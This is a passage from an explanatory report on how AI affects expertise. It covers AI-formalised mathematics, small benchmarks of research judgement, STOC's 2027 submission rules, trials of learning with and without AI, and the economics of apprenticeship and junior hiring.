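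The theorem is also unusually easy to specify. It fits on one line, and Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained it, so Anthropic could have a program confirm that the agents' statement matched Mathlib's. Even if the agents had defined a Jacobian wrongly, the final theorem would still be true, because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. But anyone who reused the wrong definition elsewhere would inherit the mistake.

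An expert still checked the September proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a £1 million grant to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran Comparator on it. The Next Web reports that he also had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the hundred or so it found. This let him look for cheating without reading 13 million lines, but he had to know where cheating was possible.

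Buzzard writes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" from the proof about the theorem, which they already believed, but a great deal about what AI can now formalise. He still plans to create a document that helps people explore the modern proof. The code can't currently go into Mathlib because the library's human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-generated code and already have about 3,000 open proposals.

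Checking on this scale is expensive. The Next Web estimates that the September run would have cost $300,000 at Anthropic's list price for a comparable model. But an individual can afford smaller projects. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Research that no program can check

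Nobody can write a test for whether a research question was worth asking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and these researchers may have preferred their own approach. But their earlier work let them judge the results, whereas a novice would have seen code that ran and a finished write-up.

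A model might do the judging instead. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

Even that may be generous. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about

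1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.10

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 70%. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so there is no sign that more capable models do this better. A novice who let one of these models choose between two proposals would do little better than by choosing at random.

People match the expert labels only 77% of the time, so some of the labels are probably debatable, and a model could lose marks for a sensible choice.

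Experts make mistakes on questions with definite answers too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 of the final answers right. The researchers had first marked several of those answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. Physicists could settle those disagreements by redoing the calculations. There may be no comparable way to settle a disagreement between an expert and a model about which research proposal is better.

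### Is AI pulling ahead only where machines can check it?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program marks the answers, while human judgement of research is slow, expensive and inconsistent. If they are right, how well a novice can do with AI depends heavily on the field. Novices using AI could soon produce valid proofs that few experts could have found, but still be unable to tell a promising research plan from a dull one.

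The gap may not be growing. In METR's November tests, models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. The solution to problem 1196 also contained an idea that specialists found original, although nobody had written a test for originality.

The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves. In May 2026 Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize". Four months later, agents had formalised one of the most famous proofs in mathematics and the theory it depends on, so a proof checker could take on work that had needed a human referee that spring.

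There is fairly strong evidence of a gap today, but weaker evidence that it is widening. Open-ended tests are small and their labels are uncertain, so slow progress on them is hard to distinguish from no progress. Determining whether the gap is widening would take repeated tests of the same kind over several years, with enough cases to detect a modest improvement.

### A conference that tests its authors

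Theoretical computer scientists already have to deal with papers whose authors may not understand them. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. It worries about the number of papers, their quality, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

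For its 2027 conference, STOC limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the organisers make every paper public. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result and the ideas behind the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for the slides but not for the presentation itself. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

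In early November the public list of STOC submissions had 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. Reviewers may have fewer to read, because papers still without a video at a later deadline count as withdrawn. The increase can't show how many authors lack expertise, because experienced theorists also write papers faster with AI.

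The new papers are not necessarily bad. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. The machine-learning conference ICLR uses a cruder filter, which allows most authors 20 papers but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. A newcomer with two excellent results could therefore submit only one of them.

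Lance Fortnow, in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), thinks the videos will help show that at least one author understands the paper. He worries that they will disadvantage non-native English speakers, and that the limit of five papers could hurt students whose supervisors publish a lot. Authors could also read out an explanation that a model wrote, though he expects viewers would easily notice.

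## Do people learn a field while AI helps them work in it?

STOC asks authors to explain their results because a good paper no longer shows that its author understands it. Employers and teachers have the same difficulty judging beginners who use AI every day. The difficulty would be temporary if these beginners gradually learned to work without AI and became specialists. Most researchers who have retested people without AI did so within minutes or hours. In trials of this kind, consultants at Boston Consulting Group retained nothing measurable, while German IT apprentices understood their tasks at least as well as a control group. In an experiment with patent lawyers, researchers waited about three months before retesting.

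### Patent lawyers with and without their tool

A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. Lawyers learn to write claims over several years under the guidance of senior colleagues. A single word, such as "must" or "essential", can needlessly narrow the protection. Patent lawyers call such words "patent profanity".

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. The researchers gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers an AI writing tool and had the other 43 work without one. The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google product that could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and point out inconsistencies. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026. During that time Google updated InFlow several times and switched its main chat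 model to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The lawyers took three tests, according to 박정환's (2026) detailed Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*.

| When | Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (control / AI group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About day 10 | Draft claims and a description for an invention | AI group | 35 / 70 |
| About day 90 | Do the same for a different, harder invention | AI group | 31 / 67 |
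| About day 90 | Correct a draft full of errors and comment on it | Nobody | 29 / 62 |

Lawyers from a separate firm graded the work blind, two for each piece. They assessed whether the patent would hold up in court, described the invention accurately, and had complete, clear and usefully broad wording.

AI raised the drafts' scores by 0.34 standard deviations at day 10 and 0.38 at day 90. Juniors, which the trial defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors. The benefit hardly grew between the two tests, so the lawyers seem to have got most of it as soon as they had the tool. But the second task was harder, so the two figures are difficult to compare.

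On the test without AI, seniors who had used InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the researchers, reports that scores were more spread out among juniors who had used InFlow, with more high scores and more low ones.

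### Does AI equalise performance but not skill?

Autor, an economist at MIT, calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already had a mental model of the work could use the tool to improve their own skills. He also warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*).

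The idea is plausible because a senior lawyer can compare a suggested claim with hundreds of others and work out why it is better or worse. A junior has fewer to compare it with, so may accept a good suggestion without learning why it is good.

The trial offers only weak support for it, though, because just 24 juniors took the test without AI, and only seven of them were in the control group. With scores measured in standard deviations, the margin of error for juniors is roughly

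1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.88

Juniors could therefore have gained more than the seniors did, or lost just as much. The same calculation for the 45 seniors with AI and 22 without gives a margin of error of 0.51, slightly more than the 0.45 they gained. The researchers' analysis may be more precise, since they can adjust for differences between firms. But Autor's phrase is about the difference between seniors and juniors, which has a margin of error of about 1.0, so a difference of 0.45 is far too small to establish that AI affected the two groups differently.

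The wider spread among juniors depends on the same few people. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation in a group of 17 would have to be about 2.3 times that in a group of seven before a standard test could rule out chance.

About a third of the lawyers didn't complete all the tests (33% of the control group and 31% of the AI group). The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

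The unaided task is a bigger concern. It involved correcting someone else's draft, which is close to what senior lawyers normally do. The lawyers did not write a draft without AI at day 90, so the trial would have missed any improvement or decline in the juniors' drafting, the skill they had practised most.

An AI had also written the faulty draft, so lawyers who had spent three months reading InFlow's suggestions may only have learned where AI-written text tends to go wrong. That skill is useful but narrower than legal judgement. Learning this could even explain why seniors gained more, if they were the ones who noticed InFlow's mistakes.

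The trial's original plan would have given clearer answers. It was for up to 350 lawyers to correct drafts in both rounds, according to the trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025). First-round scores would have shown how much each lawyer improved, which matters a lot when a control group has seven people. The plan also called for comparing real patents written for Google before and during the trial.

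Lichtenberg reports that Google ran and paid for the trial and employs Autor's six co-authors. Autor is a visiting fellow there. The firms depend on Google for some of their business, and they chose which lawyers to put forward. Google told Fortune that the research was independent. Blind grading by an outside firm limits how much Google's interests could have affected the scores, and the company had more to gain from the better drafts than from the disappointing result for juniors.

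The trial is therefore good evidence that AI improved the drafts, weaker evidence that it improved the seniors' judgement, and very little evidence about juniors. Three months is also too short to establish what happens over a career, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

### Developers who made fewer mistakes and learned less

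Using AI may leave juniors worse off. Anthropic describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which 52 software developers had to use Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Some had an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Developers who had used AI learned less, scoring about 50% compared with about 65% for the others. They finished the task in 23 minutes rather than 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

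People often quote the loss in quiz scores as 17%. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz. That is 15 percentage points, or about 23% of the control group's score. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or very large.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The AI prevented mistakes that people would have learned from. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the task and had to fix them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one.

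Developers who used AI in different ways got very different scores.

| How they used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
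| Began by themselves, then relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows all let the AI write the code. Those who then asked about it took less than five minutes longer and scored more than twice as high on the quiz. This is weak evidence for telling every beginner to ask follow-up questions, because some of these groups had only four people and everyone chose how to work. People who ask questions may be more curious or know more to begin with, and might have done well anyway.

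Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that in their daily work they learn faster but less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. Several thought that the effort of searching for an answer used to help them remember it. These accounts fit the quiz results, but they can't establish how much the developers learned.

People who can solve a problem alone miss out on more learning when a tool solves it for them. The German apprentices' comprehension didn't suffer, probably because so many of those without AI got stuck, whereas the Trio developers without AI finished almost as fast as those with it.

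### A mathematics tutor that holds back the answer

The best-known evidence of harm comes from schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey mathematics problems to practise. One group used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a guarded version that followed teachers' instructions and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI.

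| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The guarded tutor avoided most of the harm but had no clear benefit for learning. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as those who worked without AI, but learned about as much. Judged only by practice scores, both tools would have looked like a great success.

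Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the guarded version also had the correct solution to each problem in its instructions. GPT-4 often made mistakes in mathematics at the time, so the students with the ordinary chatbot may have done worse in the exam partly because they had learned wrong methods from it. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students who copied its answers would still get no practice.

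### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,222 adults in the United States solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had supplied it with the right answers, so people could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

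| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (control / after AI) | Skipped (control / after AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% / 57% | 11% / 20% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 77% / 71% | 7% / 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% / 76% | 1% / 8% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with AI, so many of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. When the researchers screened everyone beforehand in the second experiment, the difference in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

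In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Hints may be better for learning, but the gap could also come from the kind of people who ask for them, or from chance. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither of those groups had any help, so that difference must come from the kind of people who decline to use AI, or from chance. All the groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but its three easy problems may not have separated good students from average ones.

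Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel like too much effort. They also think that people who use AI never find out what they could have done by themselves. Both are possible, but there are simpler explanations. The control group had just practised on about a dozen similar problems, and most of the AI group had not. Some people may also have been annoyed to lose the tool, and they had little reason to continue, since their pay didn't depend on their answers.

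The session took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over months of use. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses, so at least some of the harm in other settings isn't just a temporary change in mood.

### When practice with AI made people better

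*Learning Not Cheating* (Lira and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for cover letters. The researchers had some people practise writing them with an AI tool and others practise alone. When everyone later wrote a letter without AI, those who had practised with it did better, even though they had put in less effort. Forecasters had expected them to do worse.

In another experiment, people who only read an AI-written example improved about as much as those who had used the tool. This suggests that people learned from seeing a good letter. Many people have never read anyone else's cover letter, and a good one shows them what to include and in what order. With fractions, knowing what a correct answer looks like doesn't help anyone calculate the next one.

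Law students also learned more from one way of using AI than from another. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, April 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, as described by Midwest Frontier AI, a website about the use of AI. About 100 second- and third-year students used Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group could use it from the start, and the other only to revise a finished memo.

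Students who had AI from the start did better on later work without it, but revising with AI weakened memos that were already strong. Perhaps an early explanation of the law helped students reason through their own analysis. A student who uses AI only at the end has already finished the reasoning, so there is less left to learn, and the AI may remove a careful qualification to make a sentence read better.

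Midwest Frontier AI notes that both groups used AI at some point. The trial is therefore evidence about when to introduce AI, but it can't show that students learn more with AI than by studying a case in the usual way.

The Minnesota result also doesn't fit Autor's account very well. These students had far less legal experience than most of the junior patent lawyers, yet they learned something they could use without AI. In an interview with the American Arbitration Association, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that people need skills such as asking about counterarguments to use AI well. Second- and third-year students have already practised these. If these skills are what matters, one or two years of training may be enough to benefit, and the seven-year line in the patent trial would be too high.

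Support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept some of their added speed during outages of the AI assistant, which is some evidence that people learn while using AI in everyday work. The outages are a fairly good test because agents can't choose when they happen. The agents had also used the tool on real chats before the outages, rather than for fifteen minutes in an experiment.

However, the agents may not have learned only from the assistant's suggestions. Those with the tool resolved more problems per hour, so they also gained experience faster. The chats during an outage were also much like the ones before it, so an agent who had learned a useful question could keep asking it without understanding the software any better.

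### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

Working with AI may keep beginners from acquiring a skill, and it may also cause experts to lose one. The most widely cited study of experts losing skill is by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors in Poland. According to Scientific American, each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera). The doctors began using an AI system that marks adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen, but it was available only on some days.

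In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower, although one might have expected their long experience to protect them.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. The patients examined without AI in the later period could have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The study also had no group of doctors who never got the system, so we cannot tell whether detection would have fallen anyway. The system recognises images and produces no text, so it is only loosely comparable to a chatbot.

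Still, differences between the tasks may explain why the doctors' results differed from those of the senior patent lawyers. Looking for adenomas requires sustained attention, and the system took over that part of the job. A doctor who expects a box to appear on the screen may look less carefully without having forgotten what an adenoma looks like. If so, the doctors might recover quickly once they got used to working alone. The lawyers still had to judge whether each InFlow suggestion was good, so they may have kept practising the judgement that the final test measured.

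### Who does the reasoning?

The results are less contradictory once we ask what people would have done without AI. Suppose a learner has an hour to practise and, to use invented numbers, gains three units of skill from solving a problem alone, one from studying a good solution, and none from copying a solution.

| Learner | Works alone | Studies AI's solutions | Copies AI's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
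| Can solve most of the problems | 5 solved × 3 = 15 | 8 studied × 1 = 8 | 0 |
| Nearly always gets stuck | 1 solved × 3 = 3 | 8 studied × 1 = 8 | 0 |

With AI, the first learner misses nearly half of what an hour's practice would have taught, while the second learns more than twice as much as without it. Copying is bad for both. The developers learning Trio and the adults doing fractions were mostly like the first learner, since the people without AI could do the tasks. The German apprentices and perhaps the people writing cover letters were more like the second.

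So complete beginners could benefit from AI at first and lose out later, when they know enough to solve problems alone but still use it out of habit. None of these trials followed anyone through that change.

The table predicts that senior patent lawyers would lose out, because they can work alone, but they seem to have improved. Perhaps an expert learns more than one unit from a solution, by noticing details that a beginner misses. Prior knowledge would then have two opposite effects, making unaided practice more productive and the AI's work more instructive. Seniors may also have had little left to learn from routine drafting, and so have lost nothing by doing less of it.

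The tests also differed in how closely they matched what people had practised. Writing another cover letter or handling another support chat is very close to the practice. In their quiz, the developers had to explain concepts and find errors, and people can complete a task with AI without learning to do either. An assistant might well raise the same people's scores on the first kind of test and lower them on the second. Students who built games with a coding agent showed part of this pattern, since they made good games but understood the code poorly.

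The effect of the delay before testing is harder to assess because few researchers have varied it. Fatigue and irritation affect scores on a test given after 15 minutes, along with knowledge. A test after three months measures what lasts, but by then people have also learned from other work, and many have dropped out of the study. The best design would test the same people at both times and again after a year.

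### Which ways of training have been tested?

Researchers have tested only a few ways of learning with AI in randomized experiments. Much of the advice to schools and employers comes from watching what successful learners chose to do, or from ideas that sound sensible.

| Way of using AI | Kind of evidence | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives hints instead of answers | Randomised | Avoided most of the harm, no gain over practice without AI |
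| AI from the start, not only for revision | Randomised, but everyone used AI | Better later work |
| Practice with AI-written drafts or examples | Randomised | Better letters |
| Chatbot with short code snippets instead of an agent | Randomised | Better understanding of one's own code |
| Feedback on one's own thinking | Randomised | No better at predicting one's score |
| Asking for hints, or asking the AI to explain its code | Learners chose it | Better scores, but the cause is unclear |
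| Reviewing an example before consulting AI | Proposed | Unknown |
| Explaining the reasoning behind an assisted draft | Proposed | Unknown |

Nordqvist suggests the last two as ways for a firm to check whether its staff are learning, but says the patent trial tested neither. Both would be easy to try. A law firm could have half of its juniors mark up a draft before they open the AI tool, then compare how both halves do on a draft without the tool six months later. Even a large firm might have too few juniors to detect a modest difference, so several firms would have to pool their results.

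The guarded tutor is the best-supported design, but it was tested in a classroom, where the school decides which tool students use. Students at home can open an ordinary chatbot in another window and ask for the answer. A junior employee with a deadline has an even stronger reason to do so, and the employee's manager may too.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues doubt that limits on screen time or tutors that answer with questions will do more than "help at the margins". They want developers to train models to give weight to what people can later do on their own, as a good mentor does by sometimes refusing to help. Such a model would need to distinguish users who want to learn the work from those who just want it done, and the same person may want different things on different days. The patent lawyers, for example, had to meet their clients' deadlines while they were supposed to be improving.

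## What happens to apprenticeship when AI can do the beginner's tasks?

In law, accountancy, medicine and many trades, juniors do routine work for experienced colleagues, who correct it and show them how to do better. Juniors earn modest pay for their hours, and the employer recovers the cost of training them from the work they do for clients. Clients' deadlines can get in the way of learning.

This bargain gets around a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. An employer that pays to teach general skills may lose the trained worker to a rival before getting anything back. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that employers avoid this by having juniors earn money for them as they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

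Few juniors could pay cash for such training. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that they can't easily borrow for it either, because a lender can't verify or repossess what someone has learned from an expert. Juniors therefore exchange their labour for training, and AI lowers the value of that labour.

### A trainee's accounts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a junior's routine work is worth 60,000 a year. The employer pays a wage of 45,000 and uses 15,000 worth of senior colleagues' time for supervision, so it breaks even. Then AI takes over half of the routine work at almost no cost.

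| | Before AI | AI does half the routine work | Junior also does new work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior's routine work | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Junior's other work | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Wage | −45,000 | −45,000 | −45,000 |
| Supervision | −15,000 | −15,000 | −15,000 |
| Balance | 0 | −30,000 | 0 |

The employer still gets all the routine work done, and more cheaply. But it now loses 30,000 a year by employing the junior, so a manager who looks only at this year's accounts will stop hiring juniors.

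Restoring the balance through pay alone would mean cutting the wage to 15,000. Few people could live on that, and minimum-wage laws would often forbid it. A trainee with family money could instead pay the employer 30,000. If AI did all of the routine work, even an unpaid junior would cost the employer 15,000 in supervision.

The employer could also accept a loss of 60,000 over two years of training, then recover it by paying the trained worker 20,000 a year less than they are worth for the next three years. But this runs into Becker's problem again, because a rival could offer the worker the full amount on the day the training ends.

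### When is a trainee still worth hiring?

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain as a race between two effects. AI raises the floor, the level juniors must reach before their work adds anything to what AI does alone. It also raises the ceiling, what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. The distance between them is the

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

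If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose that a graduate produces Y a year, that trainees work unpaid for T years, and that everyone discounts future income at a rate r. Trainees can leave at any time and sell what they know, so the employer has to teach slowly enough to make staying worthwhile. That limits a trainee's output at time t to Y × e^(−r(T − t)). Discounted back to the start, each year of this output is worth Y × e^(−rT), so

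employer's gain = T × Y × e^(−rT)

The gain is largest when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. The trainee then starts with an output of Y/e, or about 37% of a graduate's. If AI alone can do more than that, the employer must start by teaching the trainee enough to outperform it. This leaves less knowledge to exchange for work, and training shrinks to ln(ratio) / r years, where the ratio is a graduate's output divided by the AI's. The results below use a discount rate of 10%.

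| Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Employer's gain, in years of a graduate's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 1.5 |

The lengths depend on the invented discount rate, so only the pattern matters. The employer loses little when the ratio first drops below e, and much more as AI approaches the graduate's level. A firm might stop training well before the ratio reaches 1, because the gain also has to cover recruitment and supervision. But an employer with a ratio of 2 could still gain more than it did before AI if graduates have become productive enough.

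Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) applies the model to a law firm. Junior associates start with more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish training sooner, so the partners profit from them for fewer years. A firm could estimate its own ratio by comparing the output of a highly trained person using AI with that of AI alone. Test scores would be a poor substitute. If experts with AI score 90 and AI alone scores 75, the ratio is only 1.2, but a client may pay many times more for a correct contract than for a nearly correct one.

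### Learning from weaker mentors

Training can get worse even if every junior still has a job. In Ide's model, people start as juniors and later become experts with the same skill as whoever trained them. The best experts train several juniors each, so good practice spreads and the economy grows. When machines take over some of the junior tasks, each top expert needs fewer juniors. The remaining juniors train under less skilled experts, so they learn less and later have less to teach.

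In Ide's model, if each expert trains n juniors, output grows by a factor of n^θ per generation, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. For illustration, Ide sets θ at 0.5 and assumes that automation cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2, which lowers growth from about 30% to 10% per generation. Ide also assumes that machines are twice as productive as juniors, so output jumps at first but then grows more slowly than it would have without automation.

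| Generations after the change | Output, compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 168% |
| 1 | 141% |
| 2 | 119% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 84% |

Under other conditions, the model predicts better outcomes for training. New technology may create tasks for juniors. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to tidy and formulas to audit. Automation may also save the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and hire more juniors. This happens only if machines are much better than juniors and supervising the remaining junior tasks does not use up the time saved. Automating tasks that taught juniors nothing does not harm training.

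The predicted decline depends on the assumption that people pick up an expert's unwritten knowledge only by working beside that expert. The customer-support assistant seems to have spread some of the best agents' habits without taking up their time. If AI can do this in other occupations, a junior with a weak mentor loses less.

Some evidence suggests that mentors matter. Ide cites a study of a large American company by Emanuel and colleagues, in which younger engineers who sat near experienced coworkers got more feedback and later wrote better code. But the evidence that juniors are ending up with weaker mentors because of AI consists of press reports about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms.

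### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

In several countries, employers have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, those with many tasks that AI could do or help with. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records up to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

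The 19% measures how far employment of this age group has fallen in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. Since November 2022, it has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so much of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap seems to have opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

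In France too, the change appears to be in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But contracts were also ending less often, and firms that said they used AI intensively had similar total employment to other firms. A firm can keep the same number of staff while becoming much harder for beginners to join, so headcounts are a poor guide to the state of apprenticeship.

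Canadian and Danish results are more reassuring. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in occupations with both high and low exposure to AI. The agency's November study found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. MoneySense reported the study's main conclusion in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

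In Denmark, where many workers use chatbots, researchers linked data on workers' AI use to their employers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that AI had changed how people divided their time between tasks, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. An average across all workers might still not show a problem for people who were never hired.

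### Did AI cause the fall?

The timing of the American decline suggests that AI did not cause all of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. They argue that employment then fell because firms had stopped replacing people who left. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

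Remote work is another possible cause, because the jobs people can do from home tend to be the ones AI can help with. A firm may have stopped hiring juniors because they are hard to train over video calls. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews studies that try to separate the two causes. In one, the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once the researchers accounted for remote work. In a German study that also accounted for the recession, the remaining effect of AI on young workers could have been due to chance. Across 110 economies, job postings for occupations exposed to AI declined relative to other postings, but the decline was not clearly larger for juniors than for seniors.

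Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they adjust for exposure to interest rates and remote work, or leave out technology firms. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. These patterns are hard to explain by a hiring freeze in 2022 alone.

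But the researchers describe their findings as patterns, not as estimates of AI's effects. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data. SIEPR notes that with additional controls, the decline among juniors becomes notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause from then on, because the models had become much more capable and more firms were using them.

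The fall in junior hiring is well documented in the United States and France, and AI probably explains some of the more recent decline, but nobody can say how much. A convincing test would give AI to randomly chosen firms and track whom they hired over several years. Comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't is weaker evidence, since the two groups may have had different hiring plans anyway. Ide cites one such comparison, which found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged.

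In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms about how AI would affect their hiring. Most respondents were chief executives or other senior managers. Among firms that ever needed entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years and 5.5% expected it to increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a reduction and 10.1% an increase. Most expected no effect on either group.

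In a randomised experiment within the survey, half of the managers imagined a lasting need for more staff to do standardised tasks, such as data maintenance. The other half imagined needing staff for tasks that a beginner could do but that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy, but the result suggests that juniors are at risk mainly because of the tasks employers give them. Employers that gave juniors more tasks requiring judgement might have more reason to keep hiring them.

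AI could also reduce hiring by making juniors better at their jobs. The customer-support assistant, for example, helped the least skilled agents most. A company with a fixed number of customers could then hire fewer agents, even though each new one would learn faster.

### From drafting to checking

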